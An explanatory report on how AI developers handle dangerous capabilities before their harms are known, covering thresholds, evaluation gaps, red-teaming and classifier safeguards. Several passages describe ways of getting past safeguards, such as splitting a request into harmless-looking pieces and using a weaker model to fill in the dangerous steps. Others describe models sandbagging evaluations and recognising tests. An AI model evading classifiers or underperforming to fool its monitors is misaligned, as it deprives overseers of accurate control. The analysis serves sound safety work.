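# Managing the risks of AI capabilities released before their harms are understood

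## Why AI models are released before their harms are known

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text, code and images and can do many different tasks, from summarising a contract to writing software. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models and sell access to them, usually as an online service. A model's abilities emerge from training, and developers cannot always predict them, so a company learns what its new model can do largely by trying it out. Some of those abilities would be dangerous if misused. The company then has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards, while the possible harms are still uncertain. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after releasing it shows that the problem is real.

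### A model that finds flaws in software

Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Someone who finds one can report it to the makers for repair, or can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Security specialists call a flaw the makers do not know about a zero-day, because the makers have had zero days to repair it.

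AI models have quickly become good at this search. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Models then began finding flaws that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic sold to the public, found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By Anthropic's count, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found thousands within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held that model back from general release in April 2026 and set up a programme, Project Glasswing, to use it to help defenders.

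A capability is a task that a model can perform at some level of competence and under some set of conditions. Finding software flaws is one such capability, and it can help both defenders and attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional fixes in its April 2026 release, more than 20 times its monthly average. That figure comes from Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a page that advertises the company's products, so it deserves some caution, but it still shows what defenders stand to gain. A ransomware gang running the same search would get a list of ways to break in.

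A threat model links a capability to a harm by describing who could use the capability to cause the harm, and by which steps. Developers usually write threat models with outside specialists. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers pick a broad area of risk, describe scenarios in which it leads to severe harm, and look for the bottleneck, meaning the ability whose absence currently stops the attacker. In a typical cyberattack, the attacker scouts a target, finds a flaw, builds an exploit, then gets in and steals or wrecks something. A model that only lists flaws does little for a small criminal group that can already get hold of flaws but cannot write exploits. Axios reported that Mythos Preview, unlike earlier models, can also write the exploits. For this group, that matters far more than a longer list of flaws. A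 state intelligence service with its own exploit writers is probably short of staff time instead, so the number of flaws a model finds could make the difference.

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than with only the tools and information they already have. In principle, researchers can measure it by giving one group the model and another only the usual tools, then setting both the same task. Suppose 10 in 100 people succeed without the model, which is the baseline, and 30 in 100 succeed with it. The uplift is then 20 percentage points.

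The baseline for measuring a model's uplift changes over time. Once Opus 4.6 was on public sale, attackers could use it to search for flaws, so a newer model's uplift is only what it adds beyond what Opus 4.6 could already do. Repairs also change the baseline, because rediscovering a flaw is worth nothing to an attacker once Mozilla has fixed it and users have installed the fix. An uplift figure therefore holds only for a particular date and set of rival tools. Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total increase, because each step may look small.

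### What testing before release cannot settle

Developers test their models before release, and testing settles some questions. If a new model consistently scores lower on tests that track a dangerous ability than an older model already in safe public use, Frontier Model Forum members generally take that as good evidence of low risk. This comparison is not available for the most capable models, because they have no equally capable predecessor that has been used safely.

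For these, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Their account carries some weight because more than 100 experts contributed to it and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. But it dates quickly, and its evidence stops before December 2025, earlier than either of the Anthropic models above. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes governments and leading experts as converging on the same diagnosis.

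One reason harms are unknown at release is that testers may not draw out everything a model can do. A score depends on the instructions the model gets, the tools it may use, and the extra software people build around it, called scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outsiders using scaffolding to get stronger hacking performance out of some models than tests before release had measured. Researchers have also observed models performing below their ability in tests, known as sandbagging, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

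Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model trained on the test questions will score too high. Success in a contained exercise may not carry over to a harder one. For example, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but then solved none of the challenges in a professional contest. Most cyber tests also check isolated skills instead of a complete attack. A developer may not know whether a score is too high or too low.

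Researchers cannot lawfully test some harms directly. They cannot have novices build a biological weapon to measure how much a model helps, for example, so they substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies of this kind found small effects or none. A later one, using models without the relevant guardrails, found that they helped substantially compared with internet access alone. The early studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and models improved so fast that the findings soon went out of date.

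Safety tests cover only the tricks their designers thought of, and people who want a harmful answer try others. Simple rewordings of a request have got past a model's safety training, and users can sometimes obtain a harmful result by asking for it in pieces. Anthropic said in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard covered in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that tests that count a model's refusals of single questions may not reveal how it behaves over a long conversation, in which a user can shift the context gradually. Requests to find security flaws are especially hard to judge, because a consultant hired to probe a bank's defences and a thief planning to rob it may type the same words.

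Laboratory tests also cannot measure some of the facts that determine harm. The damage done by a model that finds software flaws depends on how many people use it for attacks, how fast software makers fix the flaws, and whether attackers could do as well with something else, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. It also depends on whether defenders use the same tools. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors adopt AI products slowly because they lack standard quality checks for them, a constraint that attackers do not share.

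The harms of AI models are hard to measure even after release. There is strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in their operations, but Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks might also come from better detection. If the effect is hard to detect in records of attacks, forecasts of it from test scores must be even less reliable.

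Testing before release can miss rare harms. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing no such harm. If customers then hold 100 million conversations with the model each week, about 100 of them will be seriously harmful. More generally, if *n* test conversations produce no harmful result, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 harmless test conversations, the rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000.

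That calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and often they do not. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard tests.

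Longer testing before release would help developers draw out a model's full ability. It would help much less with adaptive attackers, the state of the rest of the market or one-in-a-million failures, because evidence on those comes mostly from use. Delay also keeps the tool from defenders, and a company that waits risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Governments face the same dilemma when they decide whether to act before the evidence is in. Anthropic compromised with Mythos Preview by giving it to selected defenders, which yields some real-world evidence while keeping the model away from most attackers.

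### Guardrails, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A guardrail, which many developers call a "safeguard", is any measure that keeps people from using a deployed model for harm. Developers can train the model itself to refuse certain requests, or they can add measures around it, such as a filter on questions and answers or a rule about who may open an account. A guardrail for the flaw-finder might let users check their own code but block requests for a working exploit against someone else's system.

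A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its guardrails. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker could rely on it at every step of an attack. A narrow one unlocks a single behaviour and may leave the attacker stuck at the next step.

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to find a system's weaknesses by breaking its guardrails. Red-teamers can be employees, hired specialists or automated systems. Unlike a fixed test, they can change their approach as they learn how the model responds. Finding no weaknesses is still weak evidence that a system is safe, because what a red team finds depends on its members, instructions, tools and number of attempts.

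### The cycle of work, and who does it

Because so much of the evidence about harms arrives after release, risk management has to be repeated. Bengio and colleagues describe the general cycle as identifying, analysing and reducing risks, with governance at the centre to settle who decides and who is accountable.

For a flaw-finding model, the loop has eight steps. The developer first judges how well the model finds flaws and writes exploits, and which threat models those abilities are relevant to. It adds guardrails and tests them by red-teaming. It then releases the model, perhaps to a few vetted security teams before everyone else. It watches how people use the model and collects reports of jailbreaks. It rates each jailbreak by the harm it makes possible and fixes the serious ones first. Finally, it revises the guardrails and, if necessary, its first judgment of the model's abilities.

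What a developer learns after release may lead it to tighten or loosen its safeguards. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a break-in, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. Test scores could not have shown that someone was already doing this, and it is a reason to tighten safeguards. If anyone could download an equally good tool, however, a strict block might hinder defenders more than attackers, which would be a reason to loosen it. What a company learns from one model in use can also help it assess the next.

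According to Business Standard, AI developers still do much of the testing of their models in-house, and twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 that set out how they would test their most capable models and respond to dangerous results. Outside testers include academic researchers, specialist firms and members of the public who report weaknesses for a reward. They often have limited access to the model, but they can notice things that insiders miss.

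Government institutes contribute public expertise but usually cannot forbid a release. The best-known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, as Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Regulators set legal duties. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some developers to disclose safety information, but Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to tell what effect such rules have. Companies such as Mozilla also matter, because the sooner they repair flaws in their products, the less damage those flaws do.

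Outsiders cannot always check whether a model was tested for safety before release. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, from 2021 to 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had results published at or before launch, as Arab 48 reported in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), relaying Reuters. SemiAnalysis warned that this does not prove the companies ran no tests; they may have tested every release without publishing the results. Even published results would leave open whether the developer was right to release the model. As of the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable.

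## Deciding how much protection an uncertain capability needs

The developer decides for itself how much protection a new model needs, because nobody outside the company validates the judgment before release. Its staff write a threat model and look for the step where an attacker would get stuck. They test whether the new model helps with that step and compare the result with a threshold the company set in advance. Then they choose the protection, usually before the evidence is complete.

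### From the threat model to the test

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modellers often start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and work backwards. They draw on precedents like NotPetya, malware that spread through companies worldwide in 2017, and write down the skills and tools the attacker already has.

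Those assumptions determine which test is worth running. Suppose a small group wants to make a biological weapon. If its members lack knowledge, a written exam for the model is useful to the developer. If they have read the published papers but keep ruining their cell cultures, the developer needs to know whether the model can help someone at the laboratory bench notice a mistake, which a written exam doesn't measure.

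How much protection a capability needs also depends on which attackers are considered. Most cyber thresholds concern people with little skill, and the Forum notes that companies generally set none for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most damage. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group planning a single large attack.

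In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a direct test of whether AI models help people with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people to attempt a series of laboratory procedures with either AI models or only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. A later estimate found that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at an individual task. The interval around that figure ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

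The trial is decent evidence against the most alarming claims about the models it tested. If the models had turned novices into competent laboratory workers, far more than four people would have finished. It is much weaker evidence that the models did not help novices at all. With so few successes, the ratio of the two completion rates could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.8, by a standard approximation. The trial also does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

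The trial is even less conclusive about newer models, because the participants used models from mid-2025. Finishing the series required success at every step, so one piece of bad advice could stop a novice who had done everything else correctly. A later model that gets that step right could raise the completion rate abruptly. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, so both companies had to choose their protections without the result.

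### What the thresholds commit a developer to

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has promised stronger protection. Developers could instead base the trigger on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. They could also use an estimate of the probability and size of the harm, which is closer to what matters, but nobody can calculate it reliably. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most companies have settled on abilities as a compromise. In cybersecurity, they have largely converged on two abilities, which are enabling people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks and carrying out a whole attack without human help.

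A model that reaches a capability threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards from the later judgment that the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards working.

OpenAI sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity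 in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to numbered packages of protection called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2024 all its models ran under ASL-2, which the company equated with current industry practice, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need the stricter ASL-3. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now sets out thresholds alongside the protections Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, separately from what it plans to do alone.

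One of the current thresholds concerns new biological and chemical weapons, and another concerns AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, describes two ways to meet the AI research threshold. A model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole could also meet it if AI helped double the pace of progress.

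Google DeepMind defines its first cyber threshold by consequences, so a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the company has also extended its framework to manipulation, to models that act against their developers' intentions, and to models used only inside the company. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of academics and advocates to grade the companies.

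### Protecting a model before the evidence is in

Precautionary activation means applying the protection for a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it. The model then keeps this stronger protection until someone shows that it is not dangerous, instead of being released under ordinary protection until someone shows that it is.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. The protections included tighter filtering of requests related to such weapons and stronger security against theft of the model.

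OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach its High capability level in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated the agent as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By December 2025 OpenAI was applying the same precaution to its cybersecurity planning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quoted the company as planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

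Later evidence supported the precautions OpenAI took with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. On 7 August 2026, while the model was still in development, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security around the model, began monitoring every use in which Astra could take actions, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

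In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing exploits. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. Specialists then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before strengthening its controls, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under the weaker ones for another 25 days.

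CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting flaws, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures leave little doubt about the model's capability, so the rating follows from the evidence rather than from caution.

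Anthropic, by contrast, relied on a forecast to decide that its AI research threshold had been met. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. In August it still estimated that the speed-up was less than twofold, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident" than before. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

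Zinner defends acting on a forecast because, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over, and a company that waits for the scores will decide too late. That seems right, but Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also determined that it had met its own threshold before it had finished "evaluating the implications."

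A developer can also add protection without any threshold. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January so it could strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Protection costs money and blocks some legitimate work, so a developer that cannot rule out a danger still has to ask whether guarding against it is worthwhile. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its new model gives attackers serious uplift. Let *H* be the expected harm from an unprotected release if the uplift is real, and *C* the cost of the guardrails, including the value of the legitimate work they block. If the guardrails would prevent 80% of the harm, their expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.80 × *H*,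 or 0.08*H*. They are worthwhile when 0.08*H* is greater than *C*, or when *H* is more than 12.5 times *C*. Guardrails that cost $40 million a year would therefore be worth having if *H* were more than $500 million a year.

The table shows how many times larger than the cost the harm must be. This multiple varies greatly with the two percentages.

| Chance of serious uplift | Guardrails prevent 80% of the harm | Guardrails prevent 40% of the harm |
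|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 250 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 30% | about 4.2 | about 8.3 |

Nobody knows any of the values in this table well. The Hong trial could not rule out either a decrease in success on individual tasks or a doubling of it, so reasonable people could read it as support for a 1% or a 30% chance of serious uplift from a later model. The share of harm that guardrails prevent depends on attackers the developer has not yet encountered.

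The size of the harm is even harder to estimate. Companies write these frameworks for catastrophes, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as causing tens of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. If serious uplift raises the yearly probability of a $10 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected harm is $100 million a year, and the $40 million guardrails cost more than the harm they would be expected to prevent. If it raises the probability by ten points, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the guardrails are well worth their cost. They break even at five points, but no test available today can reliably distinguish an increase of one point from an increase of ten.

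Developers know more about the cost of protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power spent running the monitored models. The company pays for this itself, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If a developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own break-even multiple would rise from 12.5 to 125. A purely commercial calculation therefore leads to too little protection, which is one reason to commit to a threshold before the developer has to pay for meeting it.

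The formula leaves out another reason for precaution, which is that a developer can relax a guardrail when better evidence arrives but cannot undo a catastrophe. This argument is strongest when better evidence is on its way, as it was for Astra. When no decisive test is coming, a temporary precaution can become permanent and continue to restrict legitimate users.

### How the decision goes wrong

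A threshold may be too vague to trigger anything. Companies set cyber thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these words leave the judgment to each developer. Anthropic's AI research threshold was also ambiguous. The February 2026 text referred to AI squeezing two years of progress into one, which could mean that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The second can happen without the first, for example when a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

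Rewording a threshold can also change which models meet it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist could have met the old wording and would not meet the new one.

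The choice of baseline can weaken a threshold even if its wording stays the same. A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger, which the Forum calls "risk creep." A baseline fixed at one date avoids this, but the developer may then restrict a model even though anyone can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want measurable thresholds, which would make evasion harder but would not remove the need for judgment. For example, Astra got a perfect score on the public benchmark, but OpenAI did not trust the score and had to build another test.

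Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability, can make a dangerous model score below the threshold. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. But a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker who can see whether an exploit works needs only one success.

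The model itself may interfere with the test. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. Testers had set up that situation, and OpenAI did not claim that Astra does this unprompted. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of low ability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

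Finally, developers decide for themselves how much protection their models need. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections, but the company's leaders can override it, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want that power removed. The reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives.

Outside review helps, within limits that the developer sets. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July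 models was low but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its AI research threshold. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The gap is so small that the result depends on how one defines the baseline.

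Readers cannot settle the disagreement themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk.

Developers that rate the risks of their own models do not always rate them too low. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly placed their models in stricter categories than they could prove necessary, even though this burdened them significantly. A high rating can also help sell a model, since a security firm that wants a tool for finding flaws may take a "Critical" rating as a sign that the model is good at it.

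## Building guardrails with a margin for error

Once a developer rates a model "High" or "Critical" and decides it needs stronger protection, its engineers have to build guardrails that stop attackers and still leave the model useful to everyone else. Every guardrail misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. Developers therefore layer several of them, which security engineers call defence in depth, and decide which kind of mistake they would rather make.

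### What each layer catches and misses

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse, which works well against people who ask plainly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Claude Fable 5, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of clearly harmful requests without its outer guardrails. Adding the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer website raised this to 99.5%.

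Training does much less against people who disguise what they want. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training blocked only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. The model judges a request while working on it, so a prompt that misleads it about the task can also mislead its judgment.

The next layer is safety classifiers, separate systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model. But a classifier generally checks one conversation at a time, without information about who is asking. The testing firm Trajectory Labs used these limits to get around Fable 5.1's classifiers. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by asking Fable 5.1 for pieces that looked harmless separately and having a weaker AI model supply the dangerous steps.

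Monitoring after the fact can connect requests that a classifier checks one at a time. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Its staff can also investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. However, monitoring comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, reduces customers' privacy, and cannot show what an attacker does with another company's model.

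Access controls address whether the person making a request has permission, which is often impossible to tell from the text of the request. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some guardrails removed, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. Vetting fails if someone steals an approved account or an approved user turns out to be dishonest. It also tends to exclude capable people who have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

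Several layers of safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail on different requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested layered safeguards by replaying a sample of red-teamers' prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. The rate was probably this low because the testers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers contained little of use. Training the model to refuse lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding a classifier that screened requests lowered it to 2%, and a second classifier that screened answers lowered it to 0.5%.

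### How engineers build a classifier and set its blocking point

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. In their chemical-weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid content about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers for every category. Software expanded the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generated new attacks. The researchers added harmless questions and trained the classifiers on all of it.

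This method lets developers respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real misuse, which is rare and dangerous to collect. Anthropic used a variant for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers. Its engineers started with harmful cyber exchanges, added versions that imitated the jailbreaks they feared most, and gave extra weight to long autonomous tasks because those make large-scale abuse possible.

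A trained classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. When the classifier screens a model's answers, it has to run while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off as soon as that probability exceeds the blocking threshold. One mistakenly high score is therefore enough to end a harmless answer, and this is more likely in a long answer because it is scored more times. Later Anthropic classifiers average the score over neighbouring tokens to reduce this problem.

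Lowering the blocking point catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrong refusals, then tried many combinations of blocking points for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. It could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations, with looser limits for single questions and for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. The choice of blocking point therefore depends on a judgment about how much inconvenience is acceptable, as well as on technical measurement.

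### What Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype built to be as strict as possible. It invited 405 people to break the system, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine reports did so for more than six.

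The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer website, too many for a commercial product. The researchers then wrote a longer list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds for blocking and used a smaller model as the classifier. The revised system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

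Those refusal figures are for a classifier that covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the classifier refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Even the narrower classifier wrongly refused chemistry questions noticeably more often than other questions. The number of wrong refusals therefore depends heavily on how many subjects a developer guards, and most of these refusals go to people who work in those subjects.

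Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to Anthropic's emphasis on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their measure on the grounds that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. If a novice had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each of ten steps, they would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. That defence is reasonable for novices but weak for a trained attacker stuck at one step, who may need only one good answer.

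For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

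The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. Even so, the result is a reason to read the 4.4% figure cautiously, because it is an average over attacks that Anthropic generated itself, and an attacker needs only one method that works.

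### A cheaper successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. One classifier read the request and another read the answer, so attackers looked for ways to make each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this by having a single classifier read the answer together with the request. Testers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

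The team offset the extra compute by checking exchanges in two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first check can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead only to a second check.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. At each token it calculates

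*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of internal numbers, *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *x*, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the probe raises an alarm, the system combines its score with that of the separate classifier, in proportions of 55 to 45. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two classifiers do, which explains why the pair works better than either alone.

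The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
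| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The gain in protection is less certain than the final row suggests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on that system and found one serious jailbreak. If it were no stronger than the design in the top row, there would still be about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. The three newer designs together give firmer evidence, with 8 serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the top-row design. But the questions and rewards also changed between rounds, and expert testers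 outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design.

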